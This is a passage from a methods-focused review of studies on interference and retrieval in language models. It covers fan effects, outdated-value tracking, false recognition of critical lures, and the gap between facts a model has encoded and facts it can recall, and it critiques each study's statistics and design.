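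The two models are also not independent, since Roberts and colleagues report that SOLAR was built from Mistral. Both were tested in the person–place experiment because they had shown the effect with categories. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be, and their disagreement about place fan is harder to dismiss as a difference between designs.

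### Discarded answers and small correlations

Roberts and colleagues removed low-probability answers before computing these correlations. They did this because Anderson had analysed only correct responses, and they treated the model's answers above a cut-off as correct. They saw no orderly relationship below the cut-off, which they call a noise floor. For "absent" answers, they set it at .35 for Mistral and .2 for SOLAR in the category experiment, and at .3 for Mistral and .45 for SOLAR in the person–place experiment.

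These cut-offs do not separate right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of "present" and "absent" do not add up to 1, because the model gives some probability to other words. If the model gives "absent" a probability of .35 for a missing pair, its answer is correct if "present" gets .10 and wrong if "present" gets .50. Comparing the two probabilities would have shown whether each answer was right, without a cut-off.

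Discarding low values can also create a fan effect where there was none. Suppose a model gives "absent" probabilities of .2, .5 and .8 to three foils with a person fan of 1, and .4, .5 and .6 to three foils with a person fan of 3. Both groups average .5. If a researcher discards everything below .3, the average rises to .65 for fan 1 but stays at .5 for fan 3. The model now seems less confident at the higher fan, although the groups differed only in spread.

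The cut-off could also hide an effect. If high fans lowered the probabilities for some foils below the cut-off, the analysis would omit the clearest cases of interference. Reporting the correlations at several cut-offs, or fixing one cut-off in advance and testing it on new lists, would show how much the result depends on the choice.

In the category experiment, Roberts and colleagues counted correlations above .3 as significant, a threshold they took from a statistics textbook. The threshold concerns the size of a correlation, but whether chance could produce one that large depends on the number of observations. Each list left out about 30 members of a category, and with 30 independent observations a correlation has to reach about .36 to pass the usual 5% test. Ten lists per category provide more observations, but these are not independent, because the lists reuse the same 60 or so items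 with the same typicality ratings. The experiment also produced 120 correlations, one for each combination of six models, ten categories, and present or absent items. A correlation of .3 means that typicality accounts for 9% of the variation in probability among the answers that were kept.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be small compared with the probabilities, and that they don't know whether the effects cause errors. A fall from .90 to .85 in the probability of "absent" doesn't change the model's answer. Their analysis was also poorly suited to finding errors, because it excluded answers in which the model gave the correct word a low probability. It took an experiment with much higher fans to show whether interference makes a model answer wrongly.

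### Longer lists, repeated facts and nonsense words

Cao and colleagues started with a modest version of the task, in which GPT-4.1 read 32 facts about people in places and then judged 32 targets and 32 foils. The facts used 32 people and 32 places once each in the fan 1 condition, and 16 people and 16 places twice each in the fan 2 condition, so the number of facts stayed the same. From fan 1 to fan 2, accuracy fell from .991 to .915 and d' from about 4.1 to about 3.1.

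For comparison, they cite d' estimates of 3.92 at fan 1 and 2.45 at fan 2 for people who had studied pairs briefly and then had ample time to answer. In another human experiment, by Schneider and Anderson (2012), a higher fan slowed the rise of accuracy over time but left its final level unchanged. The fan effect in people may therefore be only a delay or may include lasting errors, depending on the experiment. Lasting errors also appeared in a new human experiment in *The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), where 112 people scored 91% at fan 1 and 72% at fan 4.

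Lengthening the list from 32 facts to 40 lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same task, with some fluctuations. Cao and colleagues count this as a similarity to people, who recall a smaller share of a longer list. But GPT-4.1 took a recognition test, and list length has little or no effect on people's recognition when experimenters control for delay and attention. The model's decline therefore differs from the human results in those controlled experiments.

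Repeating one fact up to four extra times did not noticeably harm the model's recognition of the others. The same is true of people's recognition, but in free recall, where people list whatever they remember, strengthening some items does hurt recall of the rest. The model's result is only mild evidence because the researchers repeated just one fact in a list of 32.

Replacing each person, each place or both with a nonsense string such as "s3mc01m" lowered accuracy only a little, from .994 to .968 at most. Hits fell slightly and false alarms rose slightly, as they do in people, but people have much more trouble with meaningless material. Cao and colleagues classify the model's robustness as a difference from people. This robustness also made it practical to use nonsense names in their largest experiment.

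Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, showed broadly similar trends on these tasks, with lower accuracy and some irregular results. Each condition had only one run, so it is hard to tell whether the irregular results are accidents of the particular lists used.

### GPT-4.1 with fans from 1 to 20

In a 2026 revision of their study, Cao and colleagues extended the fan to 20. A program generated nonsense names for objects and locations and paired them at fan levels of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. Each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, so there were 20 facts at fan 1 and 400 at fan 20. All 980 facts went into one list in random order. GPT-4.1 then judged 980 targets and 980 foils, also in random order. The researchers ran the procedure five times, with new names each time, for 9,800 test questions in all.

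They scored an answer as "old" when the log-odds of "old" against "new" were above zero. The results at the two ends of the range were:

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .970 | .988 |
| False-alarm rate | .169 | .525 |
| Mean log-odds, targets | about 6.6 | about 8.3 |
| Mean log-odds, foils | about −4.7 | about 0 |

GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all of the studied pairs at every fan. It wrongly accepted about one in six foils at fan 1 and slightly more than half at fan 20. This error rate changed little between fan 1 and fan 2 and began to rise at fan 3.

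The rates give the following values of d':

Fan 1: z(.970) − z(.169) = 1.88 − (−0.96) = 2.84

Fan 20: z(.988) − z(.525) = 2.26 − 0.06 = 2.19

The model distinguished targets from foils less well at fan 20, but still far better than chance. It also answered yes more readily, with the criterion measure c changing from −0.46 to −1.16. The cut-off stayed at zero log-odds throughout, so this change does not reflect a more lenient rule. The foils' scores moved up towards the cut-off, and because c is measured from the midpoint between targets and foils, that movement alone makes c more negative.

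Neither d' nor the version of it that allows for unequal spreads fell steadily between the lowest and highest fan. The adjusted version matters here because the spreads of the target and foil scores grew further apart. At fan 20, the middle half of the foil scores covered four times the range of the middle half of the target scores. The safest conclusion is that false alarms rose greatly with fan and that the model discriminated less well at fan 20 than at its best.

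Cao and colleagues also report overall accuracies of .893 at fan 1 and .740 at fan 20. With equal numbers of targets and foils, the hit and false-alarm rates would instead give .901 and .732. The researchers may have calculated the accuracies from the words the model printed and the rates from the log-odds. Alternatively, the numbers of targets and foils may have been unequal. Five sets of 20 foils make 100 foils at fan 1, but no count out of 100 gives the false-alarm rate of .169. If there were 124 foils and 21 false alarms, the rate would be .169, and with 97 hits on 100 targets the accuracy would be .893, as reported.

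The design makes unequal numbers likely. Twenty objects and 20 locations can form only 400 pairs, and at fan 20 the model studied 400 different pairs. No unstudied pair was left to serve as a foil, so some pairs must have combined elements from different fan levels. At fan 12, the model studied 240 of the 400 pairs, and the remaining 160 were too few for 240 different foils. Cao and colleagues do not explain how they solved this when they describe their materials. If foils at the highest fans mixed elements from different levels, they may have been easier or harder to reject than those at lower fans, which could partly explain why d' did not fall steadily. False alarms began to rise well before these levels, so this problem cannot account for the whole rise.

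The testing procedure also affected the results. The model answered all 1,960 questions of a set in one growing context that kept the study list and every earlier question. Accuracy fell from .914 over the first 280 questions to .671 over the last 280. The hit rate rose slightly, from .955 to .990, but the false-alarm rate rose from .127 to .649, and d' fell from 2.83 to 1.92. Continuing the test raised the false-alarm rate more than increasing the fan from 1 to 20 did.

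The context grew longer with each question, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of question position and context length. A long context might make the list harder to use regardless of what it contains. The content of the earlier questions may also have interfered, because each one mentioned an object and a location from the list, and half of them used a pairing that the model had never studied. An object with a fan of 1 in the study list might appear in two or more questions by the end of the test, which raises its effective fan. Cao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model was just repeating its previous answer, because it accepted foils equally often after an "old" and a "new" answer.

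Questions from all fan levels were in random order, so position does not explain the difference between fan 1 and fan 20. Position does affect the size of that difference, because it is an average over short and very long contexts. Elements with a high fan also appeared in many more test questions, so their effective fan rose faster as the test went on. Giving the model a fresh copy of the study list for each question, as Roberts and colleagues did, would remove this problem. The researchers could then add unrelated text of various lengths to measure the effect of context length separately.

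### Foils that become more convincing

Despite using different measures, both studies found that interference mainly affected judgments of unstudied pairs, with little loss of the studied ones. Mistral and SOLAR became less sure that an unstudied pair was absent when its person appeared in more facts, and GPT-4.1 accepted more unstudied pairs as their elements became more common in the list. The evidence from GPT-4.1 is much stronger because it includes actual errors and doesn't depend on discarding answers.

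With a high fan, GPT-4.1's mean score rose by about 1.7 for targets and about 4.7 for foils, so the gap between them shrank from about 11.3 to 8.3. If a high fan simply weakened the model's memory for each fact, targets would get lower scores and the hit rate would fall.

This pattern also differs from the loss of activation in ACT-R. If the attention weights add up to 1, the activation of a studied fact falls by ln 20, or about 3.0, when the fans of both cues rise from 1 to 20. Cao and colleagues take the rise in target scores as evidence against such an account. But the log-odds of "old" measure something different from activation. ACT-R was designed to explain how long retrieval takes, and a person can retrieve a fact slowly and still be certain of it. A model that answers in one step has no response time that could show such a delay.

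Cao and colleagues prefer global matching, a family of theories in which a person compares the test item with everything on the list at once and adds up the similarities. Suppose a studied fact adds 1 to the total if it matches the test pair completely and a smaller amount, s, if it shares only one element. A foil whose elements both have a fan of N gets a total of 2Ns. A target with the same fan gets 1 for its own fact and s for each of the 2(N − 1) other facts that share an element with it. From fan 1 to fan 20, both totals increase by 38s. This explains why foils become more convincing and why targets do not weaken.

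The simplest version of the theory does not fit perfectly, because it predicts equal increases for targets and foils, but the foils' scores rose nearly three times as much. The log-odds may not rise in proportion to total similarity, or the model may rely partly on matching and partly on finding the exact pair. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both kinds of theory to the individual answers. Another test would repeat "The doctor is in the park" twenty times and then ask whether the doctor is in the church. The doctor would be very familiar but still have a fan of 1, so the result would show whether false alarms depend on how many different facts contain a word or just on how often the word appears.

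Human results do not clearly favour either pattern. In an experiment by Reder and Ross, which Cao and colleagues cite, the false-alarm rate rose from .09 at fan 1 to .22 at fan 4 and the hit rate did not fall consistently, much as in GPT-4.1. In another, by Wickelgren and Corbett, the false-alarm rate rose from .03 at fan 1 to .07 at fan 2, but the hit rate also fell, from .98 to .90. Unlike the people, the models had the list in view throughout, so their stable hit rates do not show that interference would have as little effect on facts stored in their weights.

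At high fan, GPT-4.1's confidence in the studied pairs stayed high, while its confidence in many false ones rose to a similar level. If a high fan had instead weakened the targets, the model would have become less sure of true facts, and its low confidence would have been a warning. With equal numbers of targets and foils, about 85% of the model's "old" answers would be correct at fan 1, but only about 65% at fan 20.

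## Outdated facts, word lists and false recognition

In a fan experiment, every studied fact stays true however many others share its person or place. In a log or a long conversation, later facts often replace earlier ones. Suppose a text gives the room for a meeting three times:

- Meeting room: Oak
- Meeting room: Elm
- Meeting room: Ash

Someone attending the meeting needs to know the latest room, Ash. If she remembers "Oak" or "Elm" instead, old material has disrupted her memory of new material, which psychologists call proactive interference. If a colleague asks which room came first and she answers "Ash", new material has disrupted her memory of the old, which is retroactive interference.

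### Asking for the latest value

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference in language models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The models read a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer", where "visual art" is a key and "Pollock" is one of its values. The stream contained 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, mixed at random, and the models then had to report the latest value of every key.

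Accuracy fell log-linearly: each doubling of the number of values lowered a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that scored 90% with 4 values per key and lost 12 points per doubling would score 78% with 8 values and only 6% with 512. The largest models declined most slowly. Models in the next size group started with perfect scores, but all except one had fallen to about 0% at 400 values. In the human experiments that Wang and Sun cite, accuracy stops falling after a certain number of outdated values.

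When there were few outdated values, the wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the latest one. As more accumulated, the wrong answers came from further back, and the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared or gave no value. The latest values were in the prompt throughout, so the models failed to pick them out from the older ones rather than losing them.

Adding values also lengthens the prompt, which could lower accuracy by itself. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream at 46 keys with either 125 or 350 values each, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Accuracy again fell log-linearly as that number rose. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when it reported two keys, but got less than 5% right when it reported all 46.

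This rules out prompt length as the only cause and shows that outdated values don't cause errors by themselves, since Llama 4 Maverick answered accurately with more than a hundred outdated values per key when it had only two keys to report. A better control would keep the questions the same and replace some of the outdated values with unrelated text of equal length. The shape of the decline also depends on the updates being in random order. When they came in a strict sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a point that differed between models, then fell sharply.

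Telling the models to forget all earlier values of a key improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 values per key, and the wrong answers then tended to be values given just before the instruction. A fake exchange worked better. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply and a new request, so that the earlier values looked like part of a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values per key as it otherwise did with 30 to 45. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) built a component that suppresses replaced values, but tested it only on a tiny model with 793,000 parameters.

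In another version, the model had to state where the answers would be before giving them. Models correctly identified the end of the stream as the location, but this did not make their answers more accurate. A model's correct description of how to find a fact is therefore weak evidence that it will find the fact.

### First values and latest values in 39 models

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested both kinds of interference with the same lists. Each model read 46 initial pairs, then between 3 and 300 updates per key in random order. The final question asked for either the first or the latest values. Errors on first values indicate retroactive interference, and errors on latest values indicate proactive interference.

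Six of the 39 models were reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The other 33 had these average scores:

| Updates per key | First value correct | Latest value correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 69.4% |
| 50 | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 69.1% | 10.9% |
| 200 | 38.9% | 9.9% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 3.4% |

To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracies at the six levels into one score for first values and one for latest values, each with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, so proactive interference was stronger than retroactive interference in every one. The average difference was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the differences (Cohen's d). But the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values, while OpenAI's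 o1 scored 186 and 22.

In people, retroactive interference usually impairs recall more than proactive interference does, so Chattaraj and Raj describe the models' pattern as the opposite of the human one. They also note that the human pattern depends on the conditions, and that proactive interference can be stronger after extensive earlier learning. Their test of latest values put up to 300 earlier values before the latest one. They did not give this test to people, who might show the same pattern as the models on these lists.

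The first values were also easier to find because they were together in a separate block at the start, before a line that marked the change in the facts. The latest values were scattered among the final updates, and the model could identify each one only by checking that no later value followed.

The instructions may have added to the difference. The first-value prompt began by telling the model that it would have to recall the initial values. Chattaraj and Raj describe the latest-value prompt as identical except for the final question. If so, the models were told they would have to recall the initial values and then asked for the latest ones, which would encourage them to give old values.

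A mismatch like this might help explain the reasoning models' strange results. All six scored exactly 0% on latest values from 50 updates onwards, and o1 fell from 100% at 3 updates to 0% at 10. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to interference and report that the models gave earlier values rather than blank answers. But the average for the other models fell more gradually, and a sudden drop to exactly zero could also come from a misunderstood question or a scoring problem. Some non-reasoning models also dropped suddenly. Between 3 and 10 updates, GPT-5-nano fell from 95.7% to 0% and Llama 3.2 3B from 73.9% to 0%.

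The six reasoning models, whose results are doubtful, also affect the evidence that the two kinds of interference have separate mechanisms. Across all 39 models, the scores for first and latest values correlated at only .21, which Chattaraj and Raj take as evidence against a single memory capacity. But the scores they list for the other 33 models correlate at about .48, so the apparent independence depends heavily on the six reasoning models.

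Their other main argument for separate mechanisms is that a model's size predicted its score on first values but not on latest values. But developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts, so the researchers had to estimate them. They entered GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters, although the last two are smaller versions of the first. Wang and Sun used only open models for this analysis and found that larger ones resisted proactive interference better.

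Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The main text reports 86% accuracy for o1 on first values at 300 updates, but the appendix reports 100%. Five of the ten models in the main text's table of best and worst performers are missing from the list of 39. The prompt at 300 updates holds 13,846 pairs, too many for the smallest context windows in the study, which hold about 8,000 tokens. Wang and Sun independently confirm that models have great trouble with latest values, but they did not test first values. The evidence that proactive interference is worse than retroactive interference in language models therefore comes from one study with a lopsided task, and its d of 1.73 is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

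### Refusals as a sign of doubt

Someone who relies on a model for a current blood-pressure reading or account balance needs to know whether its wrong answers come with a warning. Chattaraj and Raj used another language model to search for one kind of warning, an explicit refusal, such as a statement that the tested model cannot determine the answer from the text.

They first sorted the errors by type:

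| Type of error | First values | Latest values |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Anything else | 3.3% | 1.6% |

They report that 8.6% of "retrieval failures" on latest values involved a refusal, compared with none on first values. They use "retrieval failure" for the errors in the top row, so the 8.6% seems to be a share of the answers without a value, not of all errors on latest values. They counted 9,753 errors on latest values and 5,409 on first values. If this reading is right, about 356 of the 15,162 errors, or less than 3%, involved a refusal.

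That figure covers more than confident falsehoods, because more than two fifths of all the errors contained neither a value nor a refusal. A missing value does not mislead anyone. Some of the other errors were clearly misleading. In one test with 300 updates, o1 claimed to have tracked every update carefully and then got all 46 latest values wrong. For visual art, for example, it gave the value from update 176.

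Chattaraj and Raj conclude that models can detect when old values compete with a new one, but not when new values compete with an old one. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they report no token probabilities and did not ask the models for confidence ratings. They could detect doubt only if a model declined to answer. A model that answered "Oak" with a probability of .40, when "Ash" had .35, would count as showing no doubt. A better test would record the probabilities of the latest and older values for each question, and check whether they are closer together when the model answers wrongly.

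### Position in a list

People remember the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle. Psychologists call this the serial position effect, and it makes a graph of accuracy against position U-shaped. In an experiment by Roediger and McDermott that Cao and colleagues use for comparison, people recalled the fourth to eighth words less often than those at either end.

Cao and colleagues found no such curve in GPT-4.1, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, which recognised every word in lists of 12. But perfect scores can't show an effect of position. People's curve is also flatter in recognition than in recall, so a recognition test was less likely than a recall test to reveal one.

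With longer inputs, however, models had more trouble using information from the middle, according to *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which Chattaraj and Raj cite. Position also affects which outdated value a model gives. In the 39-model study, when models gave an older value instead of the latest one, it was the very first value 14% of the time. Wang and Sun also found that at high loads, many wrong answers came from the earliest part of the stream.

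The two studies' results differ at low loads. Wang and Sun found that the wrong answers came from just before the latest value. With three updates per key, Chattaraj and Raj found that the wrong answers came mostly from near the beginning, as expected if the prompt had told the models to recall initial values.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the bias toward early values to the models' design. All of the models are transformers, networks in which each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Early tokens can therefore influence much more of the text than late ones. This may be part of the explanation, but Claude 4.5 Opus is also a transformer and still gave 71.7% of the latest values correctly at 300 updates, so how developers train a model must matter too. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and the strength of the bias in their successors is not yet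 known.

### Remembering a word that was not on the list

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", all related to "sleep", which is not on the list. Many people later remember seeing "sleep". The missing word is called the critical lure, and accepting it as a studied word is a false recognition. A good test also includes unrelated words that were not on the list, to detect a general tendency to say yes to any word.

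A critical lure is tempting because of its meaning, which people knew long before the experiment, whereas the foils in fan experiments are tempting because they combine words from the list. For a model, the list is in the context, but the knowledge that beds are related to sleep is in the weights. The task therefore tests whether such knowledge distorts the model's judgment of what it has just read.

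Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words, made up of eight sets of 15 related words. It recognised every studied word, immediately and after a few arithmetic problems. The arithmetic gives people time to forget, but for the model it only added text to a prompt that still contained the list. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the unrelated words. Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with human false memory. Like people, the model accepted lures more often than unrelated words, but the effect is far smaller than in people, who accept more than half of the lures in typical experiments.

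Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rejected every lure, but each model had only one run, so this is limited evidence of immunity. If the test had one lure for each of the eight sets, a model that accepts 7% of lures on average would reject all eight more than half the time.

De Langis and colleagues ran a larger test with 12 lists, 168 questions in one conversation and 30 versions of the prompt. They took their lists from a human study in which people accepted 70% of the lures. Of the six models, the three larger ones accepted almost no lures. Gemma 2 9B, one of the smaller models, accepted about a fifth of the lures and no unrelated words, which is a clear false-memory effect.

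Qwen2 7B accepted even more lures, nearly a third of them, but it accepted just as many unrelated words, so it was poor at rejecting unstudied words whatever their meaning. If the test had left out unrelated words, it would have looked like the most humanlike of the six models.

Accuracy did not fall significantly during the conversation, unlike in GPT-4.1's long fan experiment. That experiment had more than ten times as many questions, and all of its foils were made from studied words.

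The closest match to people came from an embedding model, tested by Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. An embedding model doesn't answer questions; it converts a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning the same direction. The researchers converted the words of 24 published lists and counted a lure as falsely recognised if its similarity reached .82, a threshold they chose because no unrelated word reached it. By this measure, 58.3% of the lures were falsely recognised, compared with about 55% in people.

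| Study | System | Unrelated words accepted | Critical lures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 11.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| De Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
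| De Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Barman and colleagues | Embedding similarity | 0%, by choice of threshold | 58.3% |

Barman and colleagues emphasise that they did not adjust the threshold to match the human figure. But the result still depends on the threshold, since a lower one would accept more lures and a higher one fewer. People do not set their criterion so strictly that they never accept an unrelated word, so there is no particular reason to compare them with the system at that threshold. The match is also less precise than it looks, because with 24 lists, 58.3% is 14 lures, and one fewer would have given 54.2%.

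The broader finding, that the system accepted lures more readily than unrelated words, is more robust. It held over a wide range of thresholds because words with related meanings lie close together. Barman and colleagues argue that any memory that stores items by meaning and retrieves them by similarity will make such errors, and that human false memories may arise in the same way.

A chatbot with the list in its prompt can check whether the word "sleep" is there instead of relying on similarity of meaning. This probably explains why the larger models rejected nearly all of the lures while the embedding system accepted most of them. The embedding result is more relevant to programs that search stored notes by similarity and pass the results to a chatbot, since such a program could retrieve a note that is merely related to the question.

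Results also differ between the chatbot experiments, which used different models, prompts and numbers of lists, so model size is only one possible reason. GPT-4.1 accepted more lures than some much smaller models did.

None of these results shows how sure the chatbots were. Cao and colleagues report the share of lures accepted, and de Langis and colleagues report accuracy. A model could reject every lure and still give "sleep" a higher probability of having been on the list than an unrelated word like "copper". Token probabilities would show this difference, and whether Gemma 2 9B was less sure of the lures it accepted than of the words it had studied.

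## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A person who fails to recall a word from a list may have lost it from memory, or may still have it but lack the right cue. In 1966 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had students study lists of words grouped under category names. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than students who didn't. When the second group then saw the names, they recalled words they had just missed. Tulving and Pearlstone called a memory available if the person still has it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand.

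Cues also help people guess. Someone who reads "a kind of fruit" might write "apple" without remembering it from the list.

When a language model gets a fact wrong without a document to read from, either it did not store the fact in training or it stored the fact but did not recall it when asked. In the experiments with study lists, the facts were available because they were in the prompt. For facts in the weights, researchers have to establish separately whether the model stored them. This matters to developers because a larger model or more training text might supply a missing fact, but a fact that is stored and not recalled calls for a better way of retrieving it.

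### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell missing facts from inaccessible ones in 13 models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. Each fact links two things, in the order in which the article mentions them. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money states that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The models answered ten questions about each fact:

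- a completion task, in which the model continues the article's text from the point just before "Bobby Paterson"
- a contextual question, with the same text but a question about the bassist in place of the unfinished sentence
- two direct questions about the bassist without the article's text, one close to its wording and one in everyday language
- two reversed questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band
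- a multiple-choice version of each direct and reversed question.

Each model answered every question eight times with thinking, or written reasoning before the answer, and eight times without, for about 4.5 million answers in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and on a sample of 4,160 its grades agreed with GPT-5's 98% of the time. The score for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

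and a model passes if g is above .5. The score leaves out the few answers that were only partly right or that the grader could not judge.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes the completion task or the contextual question without thinking. It counts as known if the model passes all four direct and reversed questions. Neither definition uses the multiple-choice versions. The table gives the results for five of the models as percentages of all facts.

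| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all of the facts, but when answering without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. By these definitions, most of the strongest models' errors are recall failures, meaning errors on facts that the model has encoded.

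Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily retrieve them better. In the Gemma 3 series, the share of facts that the model had neither encoded nor learned to answer fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share encoded but not known without thinking rose to about 40%. But a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, so that second share can grow as models encode more facts. Among encoded facts, the share known without thinking rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest, so retrieval also improved with size, at least in this series.

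### Guessing from context, and a strict standard for knowing

The completion task gives the model a passage, about 116 words long on average, from which it might guess the answer, much as people can use category names to guess words in a word-list experiment. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro select facts whose answers were hard to guess and were the only ones that fit the passage. They also switched thinking off so that a model could not work out the answer in writing. Gemma 3 1B's low score suggests that a model with little knowledge can rarely guess the answers from the passages.

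GPT-5 could still guess better than Gemma 3 1B, because it has encoded more about Scottish musicians. A more direct check would use passages about events after the model's training data ended. The model can't have encoded those facts, so its pass rate would measure how often the context is enough by itself. The facts tested also come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which favours high scores, so 95–98% is not an estimate for facts in general.

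The definitions enlarge the gap between encoded and known facts. To count as encoded, a fact needs a pass on either of two tasks, but to count as known it needs a pass on all four questions. A pass requires at least five correct answers in eight attempts. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, whatever the question, it will pass about 81% of the time. It then has a 96% chance of passing at least one of two tasks, but a 42% chance of passing all four questions. Such a fact would often count as encoded but not known, although the model retrieves it equally well in every context.

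Borderline facts like this can't explain the whole gap. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other pass marks, and the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts even when they had to be right more than 99% of the time to pass. Wording also contributed little, since none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference between the article's phrasing and everyday phrasing.

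The direction of the question matters much more. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. These figures imply that it failed in both directions for only about 8%. So for most of the facts that count as encoded but not known, GPT-5 could reliably name either the bassist or the band, but not both.

The encoding tasks ask for the bassist, so the fairest comparison is with the direct questions alone. On those questions, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts, roughly half the figure under the full rule. That is still a substantial number of facts that the model could produce when given the article's text but not when asked directly.

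### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. It helped even though questions such as the name of a bassist don't require several steps of reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might let the model derive the fact from others, for example by using a band's home town to narrow down a venue. Or the model might write down related details that act as cues for the fact.

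With thinking, the models trained to use it answered more questions correctly nearly every time, whereas greater variety in their answers would have produced more occasional successes. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, reasoned only because they were prompted to. When they reasoned, most of them answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently, as the variety explanation predicts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the trained models use thinking mainly to retrieve stored facts.

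That is plausible, but the contrast between encoded and unencoded facts supports it less than it seems to. Facts that a model fails to reproduce even with the article's text are probably also the hardest to derive, so thinking would help less with them even if it worked by derivation. The recovery rate also counts facts that the model got right only with thinking, without subtracting those it got right only without thinking. Repeating the test without thinking would show how many borderline facts pass on a second attempt by chance.

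### Rare facts

Earlier research found that models do badly on facts that rarely appear in their training text, and usually attributed this to limited storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth, using page views as a rough substitute for how often a fact appears in training. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. They conclude that the strongest models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

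Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on rare facts were failures of recall, since about 35% of all the rare facts were encoded but not known and 5.5% were not encoded. This doesn't show that rarity affects recall more than encoding, because the encoding scores are close to 100% and have little room to differ. The model was 11 times as likely not to have encoded a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one it had encoded (36.7% against 15.4%). In log-odds, too, the difference in encoding is about twice the difference in recall. Rarity seems to make facts both less likely to be encoded and harder to recall when they are.

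Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11, narrowing the gap between them to 12.5 points.

### Reversed questions

In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed questions that gave B and asked for A. Someone who has learned that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson can usually say which band Paterson played in, but a model may not be able to. One explanation is that training stores the link in only one direction.

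Calderon and colleagues found worse recall on reversed questions in 12 of their 13 models. But on the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They argue that a model with only a one-way link should fail reversed questions in both formats. In their view, the models have the link in both directions but can't produce the answer when the question is asked in the unfamiliar direction.

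The multiple-choice result shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, so an error on the reversed question is a recall failure. It doesn't show whether the model has a link from the bassist to the band that it fails to use, or no such link. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can follow its original link from the band to the bassist and check whether the bassist matches the one in the question. A model with only that link could therefore recognise the answer to a reversed question.

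The wrong answers may also be harder to rule out for one question than for the other. In the published example, one wrong answer to the reversed question is "Friends Again", a band named in the question as the earlier group, so a model can rule it out just by reading the question. The wrong answers to the direct question include two real members of Love and Money, whom a model can reject only if it knows something about the band.

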